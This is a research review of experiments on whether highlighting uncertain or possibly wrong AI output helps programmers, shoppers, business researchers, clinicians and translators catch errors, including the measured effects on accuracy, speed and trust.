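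A rough calculation from the published averages shows no sign that highlights led programmers to neglect unmarked code. With predicted-edit highlights, people changed 64.7% of marked tokens, 12.9% of unmarked ones and 24.7% overall, so the marks must have covered about 23% of the tokens. With plain code, people changed 46.5% of those same tokens and 20.7% overall, which means they changed about 13% of the rest, almost exactly the same rate as with highlights. But most of the unmarked code was correct, so the edit rate is weak evidence of whether people would have caught a mistake in it.

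In the interviews, several participants said they took a missing highlight as a sign that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." In its design guidance page *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, Microsoft presents predicted-edit highlights as a way to reduce overreliance but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with actual users.

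### What programmers wanted a highlight to mean

Some participants found it strange that a tool would show code it had marked as a suspected mistake. One called it "kind of weird" that the AI "was highlighting its own mistakes", and another thought that incorrect code should not appear at all. IBM researchers later tested removing suspect passages from text instead of marking them.

Participants also disagreed about how much code a highlight should cover. One pointed out that a single wrong token can make everything after it wrong, so a small mark may understate the problem. Some suggested marking whole lines, or blocks that perform one task. But when the researchers showed them a design with one score for the entire suggestion, most disliked it because it would not help them find the mistake. One person said a low score would probably make them throw the code away and start again.

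Almost everyone rejected exact percentages, but several liked darker and lighter shading because it would show them where to look first. They also asked for explanations and for a control that adjusts how much the tool highlights. The spelling experiment by Gadala's team gives some reason to doubt that people would choose the setting that suits them best.

### Code translation at IBM

Earlier work at IBM found that programmers struggled to make sense of token probability. In *Perfection Not Required?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021) interviewed 11 of the company's software engineers and showed them a function that TransCoder, a translation model, had converted from Java to Python, with low-probability tokens in red. The engineers wondered why brackets, quotation marks and comments were red. One said he would have written a highlighted line himself "with 100% confidence". Many assumed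 that the translator followed fixed rules, which would leave little reason for uncertainty about a bracket.

The engineers understood the highlights better when they saw a version with alternative translations in pop-up menus. They realised that a red token meant the model had other options, which might be equally good. Two engineers also found a real mistake in a loop by comparing the alternatives. However, all 11 saw the versions in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time with the code.

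Agarwal, Talamadupula and colleagues (2020), in *Quality Estimation & Interpretability for Code Translation*, tested whether the confidence of the model TransCoder correlated with problems in the code it produced. They had it translate 400 programs and checked the results with Pylint, which looks for programming errors and poor style without running the code. They correlated the model's uncertainty about each line with each of the 20 most common Pylint messages. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One Java program used `max` as the name of both a variable and a function. TransCoder merged the two in Python, which caused the same type of error on two lines. The model had low confidence in one of these lines and high confidence in the other.

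This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Pylint flags problems such as long lines and unconventional names but does not check whether a program returns the right answer. When an error is rare, its correlation with even a somewhat useful signal can also be close to zero. A later IBM experiment, *Better Together?* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2022), found that 32 engineers made fewer errors with imperfect AI translations than when they translated alone, but it did not test highlights.

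### Can a detector predict the necessary edits?

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tested the link between probability and mistakes more directly. They ran programs written by two models against hidden tests. Stronger models repaired about half of the programs that failed, and the researchers counted the tokens changed by the smallest successful repair as wrong. For another 11%, they marked the differences from a known correct solution, and they discarded the rest. This avoids a weakness that Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge in learning from programmers' edits. People don't fix mistakes they don't notice, so a model trained on their edits would learn to leave those mistakes unmarked.

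The table gives each method's AUROC for finding lines that needed repair, where 0.5 is chance. The probe, like SpanUQ, is trained on a language model's internal activity.

| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Comparing repeated answers | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Asking the model to rate each line | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Probe on a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.78 | 0.83 |

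The probe lost its advantage over token probability when Gros and Devanbu tested it on code from real GitHub projects without training it on any such code. Its AUROC fell to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Qwen, while token probability scored 0.63 and 0.58. On realistic projects, this detector therefore fell far short of the near-perfect highlights that helped Vasconcelos's participants. Both code-writing models date from 2024, and newer AI reviewers may do better.

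Other work finds some value in token probability. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites research in which highly uncertain code tokens were significantly more likely to be wrong. That is compatible with an AUROC of 0.6, which reflects a real difference but leaves many false alarms and missed errors. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares the least confident tenth of tokens in correct and incorrect programs. Confidence in these tokens was slightly higher for correct programs on one benchmark, but the pattern reversed for two models on another. Token probability may suit other material better, as it helped shoppers who used an AI search tool to compare products.

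### Highlights that come with alternatives

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant designed to ignore trivial uncertainty. It uses a second model to check whether the first model's alternatives at each point in the code would change how the program behaves. It highlights the points where they would, and the programmer can open a list of alternatives with short explanations.

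Eighteen programmers did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant based on the same model. The researchers chose tasks that tend to produce insecure code but did not tell participants to focus on security. The finished code contained an average of 2.67 security flaws with HiLDe and 3.89 without it (p = 0.01). Every solution written with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely, because the assistant kept suggesting a common but unsuitable method. Participants spent an average of 76 seconds on a suggestion before accepting it with HiLDe, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant.

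One type of flaw did not follow this pattern. In a task about confining file access to a single folder, HiLDe users often chose an alternative that fixed part of the problem, but none of them guarded against links that lead outside the folder. One person with the ordinary assistant fixed the whole problem after consulting outside documentation. People may stop looking once they have dealt with what a tool points out, but a single case is weak evidence. The experiment tested the highlights, alternatives and explanations together, so it cannot show how much the highlights contributed.

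### Reviewing the work of coding agents

Programmers increasingly review changes that an AI agent has made across many files. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, held workshops with 17 developers to find out what would help. The resulting design marks the risk of each line and file, and adds traffic lights from a separate AI reviewer. The line marks reflect how rarely a line has changed in the project's history, so marked code isn't necessarily wrong. A green light signals approval, which could make reviewers less careful.

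Of 43 practitioners who watched a video of the design, 67% expected it to help them judge whether to trust AI-written changes. None of them used it to review code, so their answers measure its appeal rather than its effect on the catch rate. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a similar tool, Spotlight, which marks regions of a change with a severity level and a reason for checking them.

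Getting reviewers to look at code for longer may not be enough to improve their reviews. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, software engineers spent more time looking at code labelled as AI-generated but did not review it more thoroughly. The label gave them a reason for caution but did not identify which lines to check.

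## Shoppers using an AI search tool that colours doubtful figures

Highlighting low-probability words did little for programmers, partly because the highlights often fell on harmless choices of wording. The same signal worked better for people comparing cars with a search tool that applied it only to figures. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run at Microsoft Research in 2023. The first measured how badly a wrong answer misled people, and the second tested whether colouring the figures helped.

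### Misled by one wrong figure

In the first experiment, 90 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, imagined that they ran a delivery service. In each of five comparisons, they had to choose the SUV with more cargo space (with the rear seats folded down) relative to its length. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in prose without links.

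On the first four comparisons, people chose correctly about equally often with the AI tool (95.3%) and with ordinary search (92.3%). The AI tool roughly halved the time they needed, from 3.4 to 1.6 minutes per comparison. The fifth comparison involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up.

This mistake can reverse the choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one SUV is 16 feet long and holds 88 cubic feet with the seats down, while a rival is 15 feet long and holds 60. The first is better, with 5.5 cubic feet per foot of length against the rival's 4.0. If the tool instead reports the first SUV's seats-up space of 48 cubic feet, that SUV's ratio falls to 3.0 and the rival looks better.

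On this comparison, 47% of people using the AI tool chose the right car, against 93% of those using ordinary search. All 51 people using the tool chose in line with its answer, which was correct for 24 of them and wrong for 27. Most of those misled after a single query had pasted in the researchers' question word for word.

None of the 27 queried the figure again. The 2023 version, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, points out that the cargo space was abnormally small for such a large vehicle. The tool also showed its calculations, which the researchers had expected to make inconsistencies easier to spot. Yet people rated the AI tool's results as reliable as the search engine's.

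The problem persists with newer search tools. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people were less likely to answer health questions correctly when the AI-written summary above the search results was wrong.

### Red for doubtful figures, green for the rest

The second experiment had 120 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, who each made three comparisons. All of them used the same AI tool, now running on GPT-3, and identical queries produced identical text. The groups differed only in how the tool displayed measurements. One group saw plain text. Another saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a token probability of 50% or less. A third saw those measurements in red and the rest in green.

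For a number such as 47.2, the tool used only the probability of "47", so uncertainty about the decimal did not trigger a flag. For numbers below 1, it used the probability of the digits after the decimal point. The researchers had also tried using more than two colours, but this worked less well.

The first two comparisons were easy for the model, and all three groups did well on them. The third again involved the 4Runner.

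| Result | Plain text | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right car in the third comparison | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average queries in the third comparison | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Reliability of results (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Search experience (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Both coloured versions raised accuracy significantly over plain text (p = 0.02 for red only and p < 0.01 for red and green). The five-point gap between them amounts to about two people, which is too small a difference to favour either version.

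Doubling the accuracy is a large effect, but accuracy alone cannot show whether people checked the figures or merely stopped believing them. The group with plain text was right much less than half the time because the wrong figure led people to choose the wrong car. Someone who saw the red colouring, ignored the answer and guessed between the two cars would have been right half the time, which is also an improvement on that group.

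The query records show that many shoppers did check. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at people who asked for the whole comparison in their first query, since they were the most likely to receive a complete but wrong answer.

| Group and comparison | Asked for the whole comparison first | Then asked a meaningful follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, second (easy) | 19 | 2 |
| Plain text, third (hard) | 19 | 2 |
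| Either colour scheme, second (easy) | 24 | 5 |
| Either colour scheme, third (hard) | 31 | 15 |

With coloured figures, 21% of shoppers asked a meaningful follow-up on the comparison the tool generally got right, and 48% did on the one it often got wrong. With plain text, the rate was 11% for both. The colouring therefore increased checking mostly where it was needed. Still, 16 of the 31 people who saw coloured figures asked no meaningful follow-up on the comparison the tool often got wrong.

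Checking took time. Both groups that saw coloured figures were slower than the plain-text group on the third comparison. On the easy comparisons, only the red-and-green group was significantly slower.

The differences in reliability and experience ratings were not statistically significant, though two came close (p = 0.06). In written comments, people who saw colours complained more about the lack of sources, which the researchers suggest was because the colours had made them think about reliability. They could use only the tool itself to check a doubtful figure.

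### Errors that were easy to flag

These flags worked under unusually favourable conditions. For every query except the first one in the third comparison, the researchers gave GPT-3 the correct measurements before it answered. A model usually assigns a high probability to a number it can copy from its instructions, so correct figures were seldom coloured red. On the one query without this help, GPT-3 had to produce the measurements from memory, and its mistakes tended to have low probabilities.

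The arrangement also guaranteed that checking would help, because anyone who asked a second question in the third comparison was querying a model that now had the right measurements. In ordinary use, the same model may repeat its mistake, as with the self-consistent errors that Tan's team studied.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of leaving a wrong figure uncoloured or, worse, colouring it green. It also doesn't show whether people would keep checking after a dozen red figures had turned out to be correct. The main result is based on one pair of cars. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on human preferences can make token probability a worse guide to correctness. They used GPT-3, already an old model in 2023, because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its successor at the time.

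Errors that the flags miss might do less harm here than in proofreading or mammography, where skilled people caught many errors unaided. In the first car experiment, none of the 27 people who received a wrong answer noticed, so flags could hardly have lowered the catch rate. Missed errors could matter more if people would otherwise use a search engine. Accuracy with coloured figures was still far below the 93% that people using ordinary search achieved in the first experiment, though the two experiments used different models and are not directly comparable.

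*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a later experiment in which the answers were not arranged to suit the flags. The 192 participants, all Americans without medical jobs, received eight difficult medical questions, of which GPT-4o-mini had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. One group of 48 saw each word of the answers shaded red, with darker shades for words with lower token probabilities. They could adjust how much the tool highlighted, open links in the answer or search the web.

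People who saw shaded words agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw plain text. They accepted more of its correct answers (88.6% against 82.7%) and more of its wrong ones (57.3% against 51.7%). Their accuracy was almost the same (64.8% against 65.7%), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they clicked links or searched.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy did not improve partly because models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Faint shading on a wrong answer may even have reassured people, although the experiment did not test that explanation. Another group saw a diagram of the model's argument with an uncertainty score for each step. This group searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people with plain text, and clicked fewer links. Their accuracy did not improve either, so more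 detail about uncertainty seems to have partly replaced checking.

### Doubting good advice as well as bad

Flags can also make people reject wrong advice without helping them recognise it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 Americans to answer two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to count the contents of jars in two photographs. Each person answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers made the LSAT advice right half the time.

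About a quarter of the participants saw plain advice, and another quarter saw highlighted advice. Strong red marked tokens with a probability below about 37%, and pale pink marked other tokens below about 61%. Every page with advice explained the colours. A third group saw a sentence reminding them to verify the information, and the fourth received the reasoning without the final answer.

The analysis covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, because only those cases required a choice between the two. The last row shows the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. A value of 1 means people followed both at the same rate.

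| LSAT questions | Plain advice | Highlighted | Reminder to verify | Final answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 52% | 71% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 38% | 44% | 37% |
| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.62 | 1.54 |

Highlighting significantly reduced overreliance, cutting the share of people who followed wrong advice by 18 percentage points (p = 0.01). The share who followed right advice also fell, by 14 points, but this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), and neither was the improvement in the ratio (p = 0.2). The simple average of the rates of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice rose only from 55% to 57%. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

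Only the reminder to verify significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). It had no such effect on the jar task, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears with every answer.

In the jar task, the researchers measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the model's. Highlighting had no significant effect on whether they moved at all or whether they moved more than halfway. But it reduced how often they adopted good advice almost completely, from 47% of cases to 30% (p = 0.02). They seem to have compromised between the highlighted estimate and their own.

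Highlighting also slowed people down and lowered their ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was. On the LSAT questions, people who saw highlights gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones (p = 0.03).

The tasks help explain why these people did less well than the car shoppers. When a cargo figure was red, the shoppers knew which fact to check and could ask about it. The flaw in an LSAT explanation is usually in the argument, while token probability concerns the choice of words. The researchers had also steered the model towards particular answers, so the red words would not necessarily fall on the faulty step. The LSAT participants could not ask the model anything and were told not to consult other sources. They could respond to red words by thinking harder or by trusting the advice less, and the results look more like reduced trust.

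The experiment used only two LSAT questions, and answering alone first may have made participants more careful than people who ask a chatbot straight away. With about 100 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in appropriate reliance.

### Orange marks and trust in AI search

In a much larger experiment that measured trust directly, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The nine queries covered subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. After each answer, participants rated on seven-point scales how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was, and whether they would share it with a friend.

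In the highlighting group, 817 people saw some answers with orange marks only and others with both orange and green. Li and Aral placed the marks by hand instead of using token probability. They put orange on claims that conflicted with evidence they had found online and green on statements with valid references. They told participants that green meant Google had found similar content, and that orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant.

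| Effect of highlighting | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions together, compared with plain AI answers | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Orange only, compared with orange and green | −0.338 | −0.490 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowered trust in both versions, but their averages suggest that nearly all of the drop came from the version with only orange marks. If each person saw about half the answers in each version, orange marks alone lowered trust by roughly a third of a point, while orange and green together left it almost unchanged. The car shoppers' reliability ratings followed the same order, highest with plain text and lowest with red only, but that experiment was too small to establish the difference. Green marks may offset the doubt that a warning creates, but this is useful only if the green text is correct.

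Lower trust did not lead to longer reading. People who saw highlights spent about five seconds less on each page than people who saw plain AI answers, and even less when they saw only orange highlights. The car shoppers slowed down when they saw red, but they had a decision to make and could query the figure. Li and Aral's participants only had to give ratings, and the highlighted answers contained no links to open.

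These ratings cannot show whether people became better at spotting errors. Two of the nine answers contained hallucinations. The inflation answer recommended raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and the vaccine answer gave too narrow an age range for a booster. Highlighting lowered trust in both, but it also lowered trust in the climate change answer, which participants trusted most and in which Li and Aral reported no error. Reference links, tested on a separate group, raised trust slightly, and people trusted an answer about as much when one of its links was broken or irrelevant.

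## Business researchers editing flagged drafts at Accenture

*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (Gosline, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a joint field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. Its participants, 140 research professionals at Accenture, had to turn ChatGPT drafts into finished documents, whereas Li and Aral's participants only had to rate AI answers. The experimenters flagged claims that looked false and information missing from the drafts. They also planted errors without highlighting them.

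### Two company summaries in 70 hours

Each participant had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received text from ChatGPT and the prompts that produced it, could use as much of the text as they liked, and could consult any source. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three displays.

| Display | Orange: possibly untrue | Blue: in the prompt but missing from the draft | Purple: matches the prompt and other sources |
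|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | No | No | No |
| Error marks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full marks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The blue text appeared below the draft. Purple marked terms as supported when they matched the prompt, Accenture's internal databases and public sources, although a matching term does not prove that the sentence around it is true.

The researchers told participants that the highlights were part of a hypothetical tool. Algorithms and people had produced the highlights together, and the published results do not report their precision or recall. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to partly hand-made flags, which may be better than those of a fully automatic detector. Accenture had developed the tool, and four of the article's seven authors worked for the company. One of them, Chakraborty (2024), gives the number of participants in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users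 to catch generative AI errors*, a commentary sponsored by Accenture.

### Fewer missed errors, at a cost in time

People whose drafts had no marks missed 31% more errors in the first task than people whose drafts were marked, and 10% more in the second. If these figures are ratios, the marks cut missed errors by about 24% and 9%. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* contains no error counts, so the practical size of the gain is unknown. The first result could mean a fall from 1.3 missed errors per summary to 1, or from 13 to 10.

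The smaller gain in the second task could mean that the effect was already wearing off. Gosline later warned, in a conversation reported in UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, that people quickly get used to such interruptions. Other possible explanations are that the second draft contained different kinds of errors, or that people whose drafts had no marks improved with practice.

The other main results were as follows.

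| Result | No marks | Error marks | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first task | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second task | – | Not significant | 61% |

Full marks differed from error marks only in the purple text, which seems to have slowed people down a lot without helping them find more omissions. Similarly, among the car shoppers making easy comparisons, only those who saw green as well as red were significantly slower. Perhaps the extra colour took time to interpret, or perhaps people noticed which sentences were not purple and checked them, which would have been a good use of time.

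Gosline and colleagues considered the extra time acceptable because each summary typically took one to two hours without AI. But that depends on how long people take to edit an unmarked draft, which the researchers do not report. If a summary takes 90 minutes to write without AI, and full marks slow editing by the same proportion as in the second task, editing a fully marked draft saves time only if editing an unmarked one would take less than 56 minutes. Error marks may also slow editing somewhat, because an experiment with about 47 people per group, assuming equal groups, could have missed a moderate slowdown.

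Flags do not always slow people down. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), people reviewed radiology reports faster with AI flags than without them, although only 56.5% of the flags on routine reports were correct. Those reviewers were already looking for errors, so flags could shorten their search. A flag adds work for someone who would otherwise have accepted the draft.

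### What stayed the same

The finished summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text on a measure of word similarity. Gosline and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, a tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. However, someone who corrects three wrong figures in an otherwise good draft will also leave most of the wording alone, so similarity is not a fault in itself.

Still, other research shows that mistakes in AI drafts can survive editing. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners writing descriptions of videos often kept the draft's terms, and most left some subtle errors in place. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) reports similar lapses by professional journalists making short news videos from unflagged AI drafts. Four of the six major errors in their work came from the AI, as did five of the eight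 minor ones. One journalist kept a meaningless phrase about "training" railings and explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Many of these errors concerned style or length, so they are weak evidence about false claims.

The Accenture highlights had no significant effect on people's stated trust in language models or their willingness to use them. In a follow-up survey, the three groups also gave similar answers about whether they now knew better which kinds of AI errors to watch for. Gosline and colleagues take this as a sign that users may overestimate their ability to spot errors. A simpler explanation is that orange highlighting can help someone correct a particular claim without teaching them what types of errors language models make, in which case the groups' similar answers were accurate.

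### The planted errors without highlights

The unhighlighted errors could have shown how flags affect people's checking of the rest of a text. People without marks saw every error unhighlighted, so their catch rate on the planted errors would be the baseline. A lower rate on unhighlighted errors among people with marks would mean that flags had made them less careful elsewhere, as happened with spelling checkers, and a higher rate would mean that flags had made them more careful in general.

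MIT Sloan Management Review published no separate catch rate for the planted errors. The later accounts give only general results: Chakraborty's commentary, Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Wladawsky-Berger's (2024) summary of Gosline's 2024 conference talk, and the UNSW report. It is also unclear whether the 31% and 10% figures include the planted errors.

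If they do, very different behaviour could produce the same totals. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, six of them orange and four planted, and people without marks catch half of each kind. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Orange errors caught | Planted errors caught | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 5 |
| Marks, same care with the rest | 4.2 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 3.8 |
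| Marks, less care with the rest | 5.4 of 6 | 0.8 of 4 | 3.8 |
| Marks, more care with everything | 3.6 of 6 | 2.6 of 4 | 3.8 |

In all three cases with marks, the unaided group misses 32% more errors, nearly the same result as in the first task. But the catch rate on planted errors stays at 50% in the first case, falls to 20% in the second and rises to 65% in the third.

Gosline and colleagues describe the highlights as "beneficial friction" that moves people from quick, intuitive thinking to slower, more deliberate thinking. If so, people should also have caught more of the planted errors. If the highlights merely pointed to mistakes, there is no reason to expect that improvement, and people may have caught fewer of the planted errors. The combined result supports using these particular flags but doesn't show which explanation is right.

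People may also have caught the planted errors at different rates in the two marked displays. A planted error looked just like a correct sentence with error marks, but with full marks it stood out from the purple text around it unless one of its terms happened to match a source. In the headline experiment by Pennycook's team, "TRUE" stamps stopped unstamped headlines from seeming endorsed, which suggests that people with full marks would have been more suspicious of unmarked claims. Separate catch rates for the two displays would have tested this directly.

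Another experiment, *QE4PE* (2025), did count its planted errors separately. Translators corrected 16–20% more planted critical errors when they had highlights, though the highlights covered many of those errors.

### Flags for what a draft leaves out

The Accenture marks had their largest measured effect on omissions, which people detected about three times as often with marks as without. Omissions are awkward to flag because there is no text to highlight. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafts, where a lawyer can look up a citation that is present but must redo the research to find an important precedent that is missing.

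A blue flag is also more helpful than an orange one. An orange flag marks a claim that may be false, and the reader still has to find the truth, whereas a blue flag supplies the missing text. Even so, people with flagged drafts failed to detect about half of the omissions. They could use as much of the material as they wanted, so some may have decided that the missing information did not belong in a short summary.

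These omissions were unusually easy to define because the missing information was in the prompt, which a program can compare with a draft point by point. It is harder to decide what a draft should have included from a long conversation or a set of documents. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on AI-written notes of medical consultations. They had language models score the same notes with and without a single error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models' ability to score the flawed note lower was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

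The models did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. One system that worked this way flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. On real notes from commercial products, it flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. Some of the flagged notes in the second group may have had omissions that the audit missed.

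In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro's team in which physicians checking AI-drafted replies to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of factual errors. The physicians had no flags and, according to an epocrates summary, sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Readers could therefore catch many more omissions, but useful blue flags are hard to produce automatically.

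### Clinicians reviewing flagged summaries

Few researchers have tested flagged AI drafts on other professionals. Legal research has focused on the detectors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and tested whether AI models could detect such errors. The best result they highlight is from GPT-5, which had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 of 55.0%. This implies a precision of about 41%. They did not test whether lawyers would catch more errors if they saw the flags.

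Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, ran a trial in which three clinicians each reviewed 25 AI summaries of medical conversations or hospital records. The researchers randomly chose which summaries came with flags. Red flags marked sentences in the summary that the source might not support, and blue flags marked sentences in the source that seemed important but missing from the summary. The clinicians highlighted missing information in the source and then edited the summary. GPT-5 had labelled the true omissions in advance.

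| Share of true omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | – | 56.7% |
| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Flagged, highlighted or both | 50.4% | 79.0% |

Bedi and colleagues treat the last row as their main result. It somewhat overstates the benefit of the flags, because a flagged omission counts even if the clinician ignored it. The clinicians' own detection rose by about ten points, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Reviews took an average of 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without.

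Unlike the Accenture results, these figures allow a rough estimate of how many unflagged errors people caught. The software left 43.3% of the omissions unflagged. Clinicians found some of these, equal to 22.3% of all omissions, so they caught about 51% of the unflagged ones, compared with 50% of all omissions when they worked without flags. They highlighted about 67% of the flagged omissions themselves. On this estimate, the flags helped clinicians catch flagged omissions without making them neglect the others.

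The estimate comes from averages over few reviews, and the unflagged omissions may have been easier or harder to find than the flagged ones. All three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, and their task was to look for missing information, so they had good reason to keep searching. The flags also gave them little reason to search less, because each review contained about 25 blue flags and only 17.7% of these marked true omissions according to GPT-5's labels. By the same labels, only 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights marked true omissions, which suggests that the clinicians and GPT-5 often disagreed about what a summary should include.

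The red flags had less effect. The clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences when they had flags and 47% when they did not. The flags do not explain the difference, because in the reviews with flags, they edited 51% of the flagged hallucinations and 58% of the unflagged ones.

Readers noticed more omissions with flags, but their edited summaries were no more complete. When GPT-5 assessed 70 of the edited texts, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. One clinician reported relying less on the flags because they rewrote most summaries from scratch.

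## Translators working with highlighted errors

*QE4PE*, a study of professional translators, reports how often participants corrected each planted error, which the published accounts of the Accenture experiment do not. It also reports how fast the translators worked, how much text they changed and how many errors they left.

Machine translation suits this kind of experiment because many translators regularly correct machine output, a job called post-editing. They can settle many doubts by reading the source text beside the translation, whereas the car shoppers had to run another query. Other translators can grade the finished text against the same source. However, the highlights in these experiments don't correspond exactly to hallucinations, because they cover clumsy style as well as invented phrases and wrong terms that the source doesn't support.

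### Twenty-four translators and four displays

Of the 42 professionals in the study, 24 did the main editing, half working from English into Italian and half from English into Dutch. Six others had corrected the texts beforehand to supply human-made highlights, and another 12 graded the results. The 64 documents were social media posts and summaries of biomedical papers, translated by the open model NLLB. In one post, a user asked why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps, which became making an extra jump in the Italian translation. One translator changed the jump to a step, and another used an Italian idiom about somersaults.

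The translators first edited a few warm-up documents. The researchers used these to sort them by speed and put one fast, one average and one slow translator per language in each group. One group saw no highlights, while the others saw highlights from one of three sources, with minor and major errors in different colours.

| Source of highlights | How it selected words | Match with human-made highlights (Italian, Dutch) |
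|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | XCOMET-XXL, a model trained on translations in which people had marked the errors | 0.16, 0.19 |
| Model uncertainty | Ten runs of NLLB with random parts of the network switched off, to find words whose probability varied most | 0.23, 0.31 |
| Human-made | Words that at least two of three professionals had changed | – |

The last column gives average precision, which would be 1 if a detector ranked every word in the human-made highlights above all others. Plain token probability scored only about 0.10, and it also did poorly on code. The professional translators did not agree closely either, as a single translator's corrections scored 0.53 to 0.55 on average against the consensus of the three.

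### Speed

No display made translators consistently faster. People who were quick in the warm-up tended to stay quick whichever display they saw.

Subject matter made more difference to speed. After the main task, all 24 translators edited a few more documents without highlights. Two-thirds of those who had used highlights in the main task had worked more slowly on biomedical texts with them than without, some taking twice as long. The same proportion had worked faster on social media posts with highlights, some three times as fast. The researchers suggest that a highlighted medical term can require a slow terminology check, while translators can fix an awkward phrase at once. The comparison is rough because the last session included only two biomedical documents.

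The effect of language is unclear. The researchers write that highlights significantly sped up editing into Italian, but in their statistical model of editing time, the coefficients for highlights in Italian are positive, which would mean slower editing.

### Edits inside and outside the highlights

The researchers compared each group with translators who saw the same words unmarked, to see whether highlights changed what people edited. The table shows the share of characters the translators changed. The figures for text outside the highlights are calculated from the published ratios.

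| Language and source of highlights | Highlighted text: with marks | Highlighted text: same words, no marks | Other text: with marks | Other text: same words, no marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, human-made | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Italian, model uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, trained detector | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Dutch, human-made | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, model uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
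| Dutch, trained detector | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |

When they could see the highlights, translators into Italian changed about twice as much of the highlighted text and also more of the other text. Translators into Dutch changed about the same amount of highlighted text as without them, but much less of the rest. We would expect the Dutch pattern if people stopped checking unmarked passages. The researchers suggest cultural factors may explain the difference between the two groups.

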